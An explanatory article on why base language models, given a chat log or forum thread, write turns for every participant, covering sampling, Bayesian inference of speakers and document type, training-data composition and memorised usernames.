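# How base language models simulate chat rooms, forum threads and their participants

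## What does a base model do when it is given a chat log or a forum thread?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Its developers adjust it on an enormous collection of documents until it predicts well how each one continues. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), an essay about an AI-generated "sacred" text, lists what such a collection contains: encyclopedia articles, news items, novels, fan fiction, blog posts, scientific papers and chatroom logs. So a base model can continue a chat log much as it can continue a recipe. It often doesn't stop after one reply, which surprises people. It goes on to write messages for the other participants and, before long, for the user too.

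The documented cases mostly have two speakers, so here is an invented one with three. Dana, Oleg and Priya are planning a hike in a chat channel where every line begins with a username. Priya pastes the log into a base model, types one more line under her own name, "when's the last bus back?", and lets the model run. A line appears under Oleg's name: 18:40 on Saturdays. A line from Dana follows, complaining that Oleg is reading the winter timetable again. Then comes a line under Priya's name: "ok so we start at 9, I'll bring the stove." Priya has typed nothing since her question. If she leaves the model running, Dana will probably ask who is bringing gas for the stove. (The real Oleg and Dana have seen none of this, and 18:40 is merely a plausible time for a bus.)

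### One token at a time

A base model continues a text by repeating a short loop. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens so far make up the model's context. From that context, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). After "The cat sat on the", an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, "mat" should get a high probability, "sofa" a moderate one and "parliament" almost none.

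A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how random it is. The model gives each token a raw score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. At any temperature above zero, the same log can lead to a different conversation on each run. Oleg might know the bus times in one run and ask which bus Priya means in another.

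The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-document token, or when the surrounding software stops it at a maximum length or a chosen string. Finishing a reply doesn't by itself end the loop, so the model can continue with the username that opens the next line, which it generates like any other tokens.

### The assistant, for comparison

Most people have never used a base model. ChatGPT and Claude began as base models, but their developers then trained them further, in a stage called post-training. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the model so that the Assistant's side comes closer to what they want (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this step as teaching a model that can play many characters to play a particular one. Base and post-trained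 models differ enough for developers to publish them as separate downloads. The *Olmo 3* page from Ai2, a research institute that releases its models openly, recommends the base version as a foundation for post-training and the "Instruct" version for chat.

Base and post-trained models can respond differently even to a one-word greeting. In *Before and After Alignment*, Shimo4228 typed the Japanese for "hello" into two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The post-trained version returned the greeting and asked how the user was. The base version repeated the greeting, then wrote a blogger's review of the anime series *Yuru Camp*. In a similar example from Understanding AI, a base model given only a question about the capital of France might produce more questions, about Germany, Italy and the UK, because such lists are common in its training text.

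Each output is a reasonable guess at a document in which the user's line could have appeared, so neither is exactly a failed answer. An assistant also generates text one token at a time, but post-training and a fixed format that marks whose turn it is have made a single answer followed by a stop by far the most likely continuation.

### What "spontaneous" means here

People often call the extra speakers spontaneous, meaning that nobody asked for them and nobody trained the model specifically to produce them. Priya's log still made them likely, because it had three people in it before the model wrote a word. Marks and colleagues make the general point that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and writing styles.

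In *Chatterbots*, gurubot presents a model designed to simulate a chat room. It writes several members at once, each with a distinct way of typing, and sometimes a moderator who bans or mutes somebody. The output may look much like Priya's hike, but gurubot got it by training a base model on a new format with multiple participants, so it is little evidence of what base models do without such training.

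How much a base model has to invent depends on what it is given. It may start from a log with the speakers already in place, a single line that could come from almost any kind of text, or no text at all, with less evidence available in each case than in the one before.

### When the speakers are already there

Shimo4228 also gave the Mistral base model a question about the ultimate truth of the universe, formatted as a "Q:" followed by an empty "A:". The model answered that it was to be born, to live and then to die. It then wrote the next question, which was whether that was all there was to it. The simulated questioner went on to say that they didn't understand, and was complaining about not having had an answer when the excerpt broke off. As in the hike example, the model wrote the questioner's part as well as the answers, and it made the questioner frustrated.

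Understanding AI reports the same behavior when the prompt uses the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". With the labels, the base model names the capital of France, which it might not do if given only the question. It then also writes the user's next question.

Researchers who want only one message from a base model have to stop it from writing the next speaker's turn as well. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested base models as stand-ins for human users in Reddit threads, conversations with chatbots and dialogues about practical tasks. They gave each base model a plain transcript ending in a speaker label, which marks whose turn is next. The label was enough for the base models, while the post-trained versions of the same models got an explicit instruction to continue as the user. The researchers stopped generation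 at any string that opened a new turn, such as a later "User:" or the marker before a Reddit username, then trimmed any output that had still run into somebody else's turn.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) took a similar precaution. It prompted the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for stories and explanations on 90 topics, using a simple frame with the headings "Instruction:" and "Response:". Each output was limited to 128 tokens, perhaps a long paragraph. Even within that limit, the models sometimes finished the response and began a new turn, so the paper cut every output where one of the headings reappeared.

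Both teams treated the extra turns as a nuisance to clean up. Neither reports how often they occurred, so this is decent evidence that the behaviour is familiar to people who work with base models, but not of how common it is. Kang and colleagues also drew their Reddit test cases from exchanges between two people, so extending their findings to a room of three is an extrapolation, though not a large one.

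### When there is only one line

A one-line prompt leaves the type of document open, and the model's continuation determines it. The best recent examples come from a LessWrong post, *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant*, which used the base version of DeepSeek V3.1, a large open model from 2025. The prompt was one sentence announcing a conversation between a human and an AI. The AI was Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, depending on the run. The experiment produced 50 continuations for each of the three, sampled at temperature 1 with a limit of 2,000 tokens.

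In most of the coherent chats, the model added details before it wrote any dialogue. It often began with the AI's name, treating the full stop after "Claude-5" as a decimal point and continuing it to make "Claude-5.3". It then described the AI or the occasion, sometimes in the style of a press release and sometimes in that of a casual internet user. After that, it wrote both sides of the conversation. One run set the conversation at a street address in Boston in the summer of 2017, then produced a terse interview in which the human asked GPT-5 whether it was upset, whether it liked humans and whether it was conscious. Another run gave the human a username on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A third left out the human and had Grok-5 chat with a second AI, called Prometheus, about what language models enjoy.

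These vivid examples are weaker evidence of spontaneity than they look. The prompt introduced a conversation and named the parties, so in a sense the author did ask for two speakers, though not for the street address or Prometheus. The post also shows the conversations its author found most emblematic. Many of the 150 runs were incoherent, and a few turned into stories about AI or extracts from papers.

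A base model can continue a vaguer line as more kinds of document, and a thread is only one of them. "Hello" led to an anime review with a single speaker, and a prompt about the capital of France led to a quiz with no speakers. If someone types one casual line and gets back a forum thread with replies, that thread is one sample from the wide range of documents the model could have written.

### When there is nothing

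When the prompt is empty, a base model's only input is the marker that opens a document. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), a blog post, examined the most likely text that several models of the time produced from that marker. Llama 3 8B produced an arithmetic problem with three options and the correct letter, OLMo 1.7 produced a programmer's plea for help in the style of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Mistral's base model produced a travel article about Tulsa, Oklahoma. None of these is a chat room, though the problem and its answer are minimally two voices, and the plea for help expects a reply. The single most likely text can also be a poor guide to what sampling would produce, and the post suggests drawing many samples at rising temperatures.

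*Minimal prompt induction of self talk in base LLMs*, a small experiment on LessWrong, seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence. Over about 20 iterations per condition, the base version of Llama 3 8B produced no structured output from empty or one-token prompts. Language about roles appeared consistently only after a line such as "You are a helpful assistant." But the test detected roles by matching phrases like "I am an assistant" or the word "user" alone on a line, so it would have missed an arithmetic question with a lettered answer. The author also used a compressed copy of the model, fed its output back in as the next input, and reports that stray text from the interface contaminated the early runs.

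The large study in this area, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), used post-trained models rather than base models. It collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models, leaving off the chat format and using minimal openers such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. With the chat format in place, the models often answered such openers with a short question about what the user wanted. Without it they wrote freely, and over half the output from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family, was about programming and mathematics. Kwon and Zou sorted the outputs by subject, not by number of speakers, so there is still no figure for how often a model writes a conversation when given little or no prompt.

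### The subreddit simulator of 2019

In 2019 a Reddit user fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the posts and comments of individual subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Fine-tuning means training a model further on narrower material. The project grew to cover about 130 subreddits, with up to half a million comments from each. Bots posted the generated threads to a subreddit that anyone could read but only bots could post in, with a new thread every 20 to 30 minutes.

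The press sometimes missed what was new about the GPT-2 bots. Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) described neural-network bots, each assigned to a subreddit, that commented on one another's posts in sometimes heated exchanges. It credited them to r/SubredditSimulator, an older project that used Markov chains, a much cruder method that picks each word based on the last few. The GPT-2 threads were far more coherent.

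These threads were also much less spontaneous than the example of Priya's hike. The training files marked where each comment began and ended and whether it was a post, a top-level comment or a reply. Every comment carried its own ID number and the ID of the comment it answered, so that the model could learn how replies nest. To generate a thread, a script decided what was needed next and gave the model the matching header to complete. In the "mixed" threads, the script also picked a random subreddit for each comment. The usernames belonged to the bot accounts. The model wrote only what the speakers said, and it had been given extra training on Reddit. The project therefore shows that even a small model from 2019 could write a thread with many voices, but it gives much less evidence about whether a base model without extra training would start one.

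Within those limits, the model reproduced some odd features of online discussion. In sample threads based on a single discussion community, the simulated commenters quoted one another, argued with the quotations, and linked to convincing web addresses that didn't work. One comment was replaced by Reddit's "removed" notice, and the developer had to explain that the model had written the notice itself and no moderator had been involved.

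## Why does the model write every participant's turns?

A base model processes a chat log as one document. It received the log Priya pasted and the line she typed as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence showed who was typing. Her name is just a token or two, and it becomes likely wherever she would probably speak next.

Training doesn't set one participant apart either. The model's score on a training document depends on how much probability it gave to each token that came next. In a log with three people, that includes the labels and messages of all three. A model that left one person's lines for somebody else to write would score worse on every one of those lines. *Next Speaker Prediction for Multi-Speaker Dialogue with Large Language Models* (Hilgert and Niehues, 2025) points out that in a transcript with speaker labels, predicting the next token amounts to predicting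 the next speaker.

Even a model too weak to hold a conversation can reproduce the speaker labels. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) gave several small models a prompt that introduced a transcript between a helpful "Bot" and a human "User", followed by a request for a synonym for "bright" and an empty "Bot:". The smallest GPT-2 alternated the two labels with no text after them. The largest put four question marks after each label. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a much newer model with fewer than half the parameters of the largest GPT-2, answered imperfectly and then wrote the user's next message, a slight rewording of the same question. When Thomas replaced that message with a better question, the model answered it and then wrote another user message asking about the difference between reality and fiction.

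### Who speaks next

Suppose Bo has been chatting with Ana and Cy, and pastes the log into a base model. After each turn, the model gives the next label a probability of 0.40 for Ana, 0.30 for Bo and 0.20 for Cy. The remaining 0.10 goes to a newcomer. (These numbers are invented. A username often takes several tokens, so its probability is the product of theirs, and the newcomer's 0.10 is a total over every fresh name the model could put together.)

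If these shares hold, each turn has a 0.7 chance of belonging to somebody other than Bo. The probability of ten turns in a row without him is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so Bo will almost certainly see a turn under his name that he never typed. A newcomer is the least likely speaker at any one turn, but the probability that at least one appears within ten turns is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

The log might also end before Bo speaks. If it has a 0.05 chance of ending after each turn, the chance that it continues and Bo speaks next is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. If someone else speaks, the same odds apply after that turn. Bo therefore gets a simulated turn before the log ends in 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.05), or about 85%, of runs. To avoid writing Bo's turns, the model would have to end the document whenever he was due to speak, and ordinary chat logs don't follow that pattern.

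Speakers' shares of a real conversation change as two people get into an exchange and the others listen, so calculations that assume fixed shares can be misleading. Hilgert and Niehues examined a collection of recorded four-person meetings in which the speakers contributed roughly 32%, 27%, 23% and 19% of the utterances. If each speaker had been drawn at random according to those shares, about 6% of stretches of 16 utterances would have lacked at least one of the four, but 40.5% did.

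Who speaks next depends on what has just happened. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, to name the next speaker in meetings from the same collection. Given only the current utterance and its speaker, the model scored 37 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 51 when also given the earlier conversation, and random guessing scored 25. The model's score kept rising with more context, up to about 40 utterances. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) include some of the cues in *MPCEval*, a benchmark for generated group conversations: whether somebody has just addressed the predicted speaker by name, how recently and how often that person has spoken, and whether the topic resembles what that person talked about before.

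If Ana writes "Bo, are you driving?", his share may jump from 0.30 to nearly 1. If Ana and Cy start to quarrel, it may stay close to zero for a dozen turns. The 3% figure therefore probably understates how often Bo would go a long time without speaking. But he can't count on a long silence, because his friends' messages keep creating plausible moments for him to speak, and any one of them is enough for the model to write his turn.

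### What kind of document is it?

All this assumes that the text is already recognizable as a chat log. After only a line or two, it could still be another kind of document, and the model's predictions have to reflect that.

Take a complaint about a parcel that has been stuck in a depot for nine days. On its own, suppose it suggests a forum post with probability 0.60, an email with 0.25 and a novel with 0.15. Now put a username and a timestamp above it. That heading is common on forums and rare elsewhere, so let its probability be 0.5 in a forum post and 0.01 in each of the others. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by the corresponding likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

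| Document type | Before the heading | Likelihood of the heading | Product | After the heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.3000 | 0.987 |
| Email | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.008 |
| Novel | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |

The probability that the text is a forum thread rises to about 0.99. This changes the likely continuation a great deal, because forum posts get replies. Before the heading appeared, the complaint had a fair chance of continuing into a sign-off or a chapter about the depot. Now the most likely continuation is another username, followed by a post from someone whose own parcel took three weeks.

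*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reason to expect this. Training documents stay coherent over long stretches, so a model has to infer something about the document as a whole to predict its next tokens well. Xie and colleagues used this idea to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and tested it on a small artificial dataset. By the same argument, a model given a heading that suggests a forum should infer that the document is a forum thread.

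### Who might be speaking?

The same kind of inference applies to the speaker. Kang and colleagues write the probability of the next message as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and z is what the text leaves implicit about its writer, such as their beliefs, mood and goals. p(z | c) is the probability of each possible writer given the conversation, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this writer would write u next. The integral adds up p(u | c, z) over all possible writers, weighting each by p(z | c).

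One way to draw a message from this mixture is to pick a speaker first, then write as that person. A base model behaves as if it did this, although it has no separate step for picking a speaker. Its messages should look like those of people who might plausibly be in the conversation, in about the right proportions.

Suppose Priya has asked about the last bus, and the next label is Oleg's. Given the log so far, there is a 0.7 chance that Oleg looks up timetables in advance and a 0.3 chance that he doesn't. If he does, the chance that he replies with a time is 0.8. If he doesn't, he would have to guess, and the chance is 0.1. The probability of a reply with a time is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

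Suppose the model has Oleg reply with a time. That reply becomes part of the context, and the probability that Oleg is organised rises to 0.56 / 0.59, or about 0.95. He will probably also be the one with the map. If the model had instead had him ask which bus she meant, he would have been vaguer in the rest of the log.

Andreas (2022) had stated the idea earlier, in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argued that a model that predicts the next word can infer properties of whoever probably produced the text, and that these properties then influence what it writes. He also noted that the model isn't committed to any set of beliefs at the start. Information about the speaker enters the text gradually, as the program samples each token. Suppose a sentence begins by offering the best evidence about rutabagas, and the program then samples the word "sentient" to describe them. To predict the rest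 well, the model now has to draw on the other beliefs of a person who thinks root vegetables have feelings.

Andreas tested a miniature version with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles had no author labels. A small neural network trained on these articles then generated its own. Of those, 31% were consistent with an author who believed only the first set, 33% with one who believed only the second, and 36% only with one who believed both.

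A simple classifier could also identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network from the average state for authors who believed the first set, 89% of its output agreed with that set. So the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, as did the network's output from one article to the next, but a typical article had a consistent point of view.

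That experiment shows how a network can acquire something like z without any labels for it, but a list of ten statements is very different from a chat room. Each article had only one author, whereas several people take turns in a chat log, so the model has to use the speaker labels to work out which earlier lines are evidence about which person.

### How much does a short sample reveal about its author?

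A base model can infer quite a lot about who wrote a text, at least when the author has published widely. Understanding AI tested this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024. Given 143 words from an article by Timothy B. Lee that was too new to be in its training data, the model named Lee as the author.

Each word is a small piece of evidence about who wrote the sample. Suppose that, given the words before it, each word is on average 5% more probable if Lee wrote it than if some rival did. That difference would be too small to notice in a single sentence, but over 143 words it compounds to 1.05¹⁴³, which favours Lee by about 1,000 to 1.

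Training rewards a model for picking up on differences between authors, because knowing the author makes the next word easier to predict. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each author's works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. A general base model has to predict text by all of those authors, so its predictions improve when it can infer who wrote the text.

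A more recent case involves a post-trained model. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from 2026, named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also identified her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a passage of a fantasy novel.

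Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little, but when given messages that one friend had written in a private Discord channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She suspects that friends pick up one another's habits of style. If so, a model could place an unknown speaker in roughly the right group without identifying them, which would be enough to write a believable newcomer. A reader of the article suggested that models may tend to guess Piper's name because she is known for playing this guessing game with them. That might explain some of the hits, but not how Claude came up with the other friend.

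Recognising an author is also easier than writing like one. When Understanding AI had Llama continue Lee's article, the imitation was poor, perhaps because the training data contained too little of his work. In the formula, p(z | c) can be sharply concentrated on the right person even when p(u | c, z) poorly predicts what that person would write. A simulated Dana may therefore have the real Dana's lower-case spelling and opinions about Oleg but otherwise not be much like her.

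A model's explanation for a correct guess isn't reliable either. Claude justified one of its answers by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film Piper had reviewed, which she doubts. Such explanations are generated text too, and they may not describe the calculation that produced the name.

### Why do reruns produce different people?

A short description leaves much more open than it seems to. "A retired teacher in Ohio who likes birdwatching" fits thousands of people. In one run the model may write a widow who drives a Subaru to the lake at dawn, and in the next a married man who is recovering from a hip operation and does all his birdwatching from the kitchen window.

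Kang and colleagues argue that such contradictions between runs arise because the description fits a group of people and each run draws a different member, not because the model has made an error. Suppose the description leaves five yes-or-no traits undecided, each a coin flip. Two runs that reveal all five will agree on every one only once in 32 times (2⁵ = 32). Real people differ in far more than five ways, so full agreement is even less likely when runs reveal more traits.

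Within a single run, the person can stay consistent because each new detail joins the context. Once the teacher has mentioned the hip operation, later messages can take it into account. If a researcher starts again from the original description, that detail is gone. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend adding any new traits to the context before asking the model anything else. To keep the person roughly the same across many runs, they suggest starting from a long life story instead of a list of traits.

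In Bo's log, Ana and Cy should vary less from run to run than the newcomer, because the model can draw on pages of their earlier messages. All it has for the newcomer is a name it just made up.

### Does the model really compute this?

The equation is a standard rule of probability and would hold for almost any choice of z, including the weather when the message was written, so it doesn't show that the model does this. It becomes informative only if we also claim that speakers are a useful choice of z and that a trained model's predictions reflect them.

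Kang and colleagues wrote the equation for real human messages, and they need two approximations to apply it to a model. The first is that the model's probabilities match its training data. Training lowers the average of −log p(u | c) over the messages in that data, and the average is smallest when the match is exact. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the mixture of speakers in its corpus, but actual training is imperfect. The second approximation is that the corpus represents how people in general write, although no collection of web text is a fair sample of humanity.

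Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, can come close to exact inference in small, controlled cases. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built artificial tasks in which they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly and memorisation could not help. Small transformers matched those probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of similar capacity did far worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the theory from Xie and colleagues holds under stated assumptions and is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The same limit applies to these experiments.

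The closest evidence for larger models comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, then measured how likely it was to answer the next question as that persona would. The first few examples made little difference, but as more were added the probability rose steeply and then levelled off.

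Bayesian inference predicts that pattern. Suppose the odds on the narcissist start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. The probability is about 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. In the version that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, each example counts for less than the one before. Their model also covered direct changes to the network's internal activations, and its predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98. This strongly supports the claim that a chat model choosing between two answers behaves as if it infers a persona. The evidence is weaker for a base model in a chat room, and a good fit to a model's outputs doesn't establish how the network produces them.

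Sometimes the output doesn't fit any speaker. Andreas quotes a passage from a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says two sentences later that she always made it for them when they were a child. A bereaved person might write either sentence, but it is hard to think of a person who would write both.

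## What do the simulated conversations reveal about the training data?

A perfectly trained base model would reproduce the mixture of speakers in its corpus, so reading a few thousand of its simulated chat rooms would show what the real ones were like and how common they were. Actual models are close enough to this that their output is evidence about the training data, but the strength of that evidence varies enormously. A simulated participant named Dana typing "hi all" is almost no evidence, but if the model gives her a username that only one person has ever used, a particular chat log was probably in the training data.

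### How much conversation do the datasets contain?

For some older datasets, the developers published what the data contains. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set that combines 22 sources. Among them are logs from the Ubuntu channels on IRC, an old chat system; comment threads from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers; and Stack Exchange. The developers included the IRC logs because live chat has a spontaneity that other social media mostly lack.

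| Source in the Pile | Share of the text | Average document | Share of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.13% | 2.16 KiB | 14% |
| Ubuntu IRC | 0.88% | 545 KiB | 0.01% |
| Hacker News | 0.62% | 4.92 KiB | 0.7% |

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, or roughly a thousand characters of English. The last column follows from the other two. The average document in the whole Pile is 5.91 KiB long, so a source's share of the documents is its share of the text times 5.91, divided by the average length of its own documents. The IRC logs supply nearly 1% of the text but only about one document in 10,000, because each log is so long.

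Google wanted far more conversation than that for LaMDA, a model it built for dialogue. According to *LaMDA* (2022), half of the pretraining data came from conversations on public forums. There were 1.12 billion of these conversations, containing 13.39 billion utterances, or about twelve each, though many may have been very short. *Dialog Inpainting* (2022) used a filtered collection of forum dialogues from the LaMDA project and reports that some had several speakers but most had only two turns.

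Recent open models get most of their conversation from general web pages, which makes the amount of conversation harder to measure. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that over 95% of OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion tokens came from the web. For Olmo 3, Ai2 took 76.1% of 5.93 trillion tokens from web pages and most of the rest from scientific PDFs and code. It sorted the web pages by topic but not by format, so a thread about pruning roses went into the same category as an article on the subject. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the text was threads.

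In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by format. They had a large Llama model label a sample of pages, trained a small classifier on its labels, and ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the corpus, and question-and-answer forums another 0.8%. Personal blogs, the largest of the 24 formats, made up 22.9%.

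The 8.3% figure is probably too low for conversation as a whole. Each page got only the label that fitted it best, so a news article with forty comments may well have been labeled as news. Interviews and other transcripts of speech had their own category, which made up a further 2.5%. There was no category for chat logs, so these numbers don't measure how much of the web looks like the log of Priya's hike.

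### How do filters and licences change the supply?

Developers filter web text for quality before training on it, and their choice of filter affects how much conversation remains. Wettig and colleagues compared two popular filters on the same corpus. FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, cut the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised it to 12.4%. With question-and-answer forums included, the share fell from 9.1% to 5.6% under FineWeb-Edu and rose to 15.0% under DCLM-fasttext. Two developers starting from the same crawl could therefore end up with shares of conversation that differ by a factor of nearly three.

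The filter for Olmo 3 resembles DCLM-fasttext. As examples of good text, Ai2 used three collections of chatbot-style instructions and conversations, plus questions and answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. A page scores well if its wording resembles answers from a chatbot or that subreddit. Ai2 drops the lowest-scoring pages from the mix and includes the best ones up to seven times.

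If the filter didn't change the share of conversation, forums and comment sections would supply 9.1% of the web pages and so about 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining text. If it had the same effect as DCLM-fasttext, they would supply about 11% of the text. That is between 400 and 700 billion tokens. Ai2 also shifted the mix towards science and software, which have different proportions of forum threads, so the true figure could fall outside this rough range.

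Reddit is a special case because it sells access to its threads. It signed multimillion-dollar data licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, according to AdExchanger's *Reddit Is Training The Robots*, an interview with Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong. The deals let both companies get threads without crawling the site. The terms may change, since Reddit is reportedly considering charging by usage, which Wong neither confirmed nor ruled out. The interview gives no figure for how much licensed text ends up in pretraining, and Wong emphasizes how often chatbots cite Reddit at least as much as its use in training.

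She also says that Reddit needs human posters, and the company is trying to keep AI-generated posts from outnumbering human ones. If it fails, future base models will learn to simulate threads in which some of the participants were themselves simulated by AI.

Reddit threads can also enter the training data in a form that no longer looks like conversation. Ai2 had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academic subreddits as multiple-choice questions. These made up 5.9% of the data for Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter second stage of training on selected material. Olmo 3 can learn the facts under discussion from these questions, but not how people argued about them.

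### Which details count as evidence?

A detail in the output is good evidence about the training data if the model would have been unlikely to write it otherwise. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(detail | the data contained this material) / P(detail | it didn't)

When the ratio is close to 1, the detail is worthless as evidence, however lifelike it looks.

Details of format usually have a high ratio. Timestamps, vote counts and the mark that opens a quoted line come from forum software and rarely appear in novels. Reddit's "removed" notice is even more specific. A model that writes it in place of a comment was very probably trained on pages where a moderator had deleted something. But millions of pages share that notice, so it identifies only the kind of page. When the 2019 subreddit simulator wrote the notice, or left a link's bracket unclosed as people often do, this confirmed only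 that the model had learned from the Reddit comments its developer gave it.

Social habits are weaker evidence. People greet each other in plays, novels and film subtitles, so a model trained on no chat logs could still simulate a chat room full of hellos. Participants who wander off the subject and then complain that the forum has too many complaints about the forum are better evidence. A moderator who locks a thread is better still, because moderators appear in few other kinds of text, but a model could also learn a good deal about them from articles. Habits like these show that the data contained the behaviour or descriptions of it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the output.

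Specific details in a simulated conversation can be close to proof that the training data contained particular text. The names Dana, Oleg and Priya are too common to be evidence, but a simulated log might contain six unusual usernames that all belong to people who once talked to each other in the same channel. If the model had invented the names by picking at random from a million plausible ones, the chance of getting those six in six picks would be 6!/(10⁶)⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁴. Models don't pick names at random like this when they invent them, but no reasonable correction for that would make coincidence believable.

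### Six usernames from one chat log

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 the usernames of six people in an IRC conversation. The conversation appeared in only one document in the model's training data, which was 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, without looking for chat logs in particular. They generated a third of the samples from only the marker that opens a document. For another third, they started at a very high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens to get more variety. For the last third, they prompted the model with five to ten tokens of web text.

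Next they had to find the samples that might be memorised. They began with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Memorised text has a low perplexity, but so does repetitive text, such as "I love you" repeated to the end of the sample. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with how far the compression program zlib could shrink the same text. Repetitive text compresses well, so if GPT-2 predicts a string easily but zlib compresses it badly, the model may have seen that string before. Other versions of the test compared the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 with that of smaller ones, or the perplexity of a text with that of a lower-case copy.

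"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" ranked three sets of GPT-2 samples by six measures of likely memorisation, then selected 100 samples from near the top of each of the 18 rankings. Web searches, followed by OpenAI's check against the real training data, showed that 604 of these 1,800 candidates were memorised. News was the largest category, with 109 samples. Another 53 were forum posts or wiki entries, 15 contained usernames not tied to a real name, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

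Carlini and colleagues call a string k-eidetic memorised if a model can be made to produce it and it occurs in at most k training documents. The IRC names have k = 1, the most worrying value. But k counts documents, not repetitions within them, and a typical chat log repeats the speaker's name on every line. In a separate test with web addresses from a single document, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times there and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest GPT-2 reproduced none. If usernames behave similarly, the largest model could memorise the names of six equally talkative people from a log of 198 messages, since each name would appear 33 times. A busy channel can reach that length in an afternoon. Forum threads can also repeat text within one document, since each reply may quote the one before.

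Carlini and colleagues consider this a privacy harm even though the log was already on the public web. They appeal to contextual integrity, the idea that people's expectations for information depend on the setting in which they shared it. Six people talking on IRC may have known that the channel kept a public log, but that doesn't mean they would accept a language model bringing up their names in somebody else's conversation.

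Two other findings make this worse for simulated conversations. GPT-2 sometimes joined unrelated memorised fragments. In one sample, it described a real murder but named a victim of a different shooting as the killer. A base model continuing a chat log could just as easily put invented opinions under a real username, and a reader could not tell which part was real. GPT-2 also reproduced pages that their owners had since taken off the web, so persuading a site to delete an embarrassing log does not remove it from models already trained on it.

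The 604 samples are only 0.1% of the 600,000, but this is a loose lower bound because the team checked so few. The risk also depends on the prompt. The model couldn't reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorised samples that came from web-text prompts from the same few tokens, but it could reproduce nearly all of them when given all the text that preceded the memorised passage. Pasting the first half of a real public log into a base model gives it roughly that context. If Bo's log has always been private, his friends' messages aren't in the training data, though their names may still match somebody else's.

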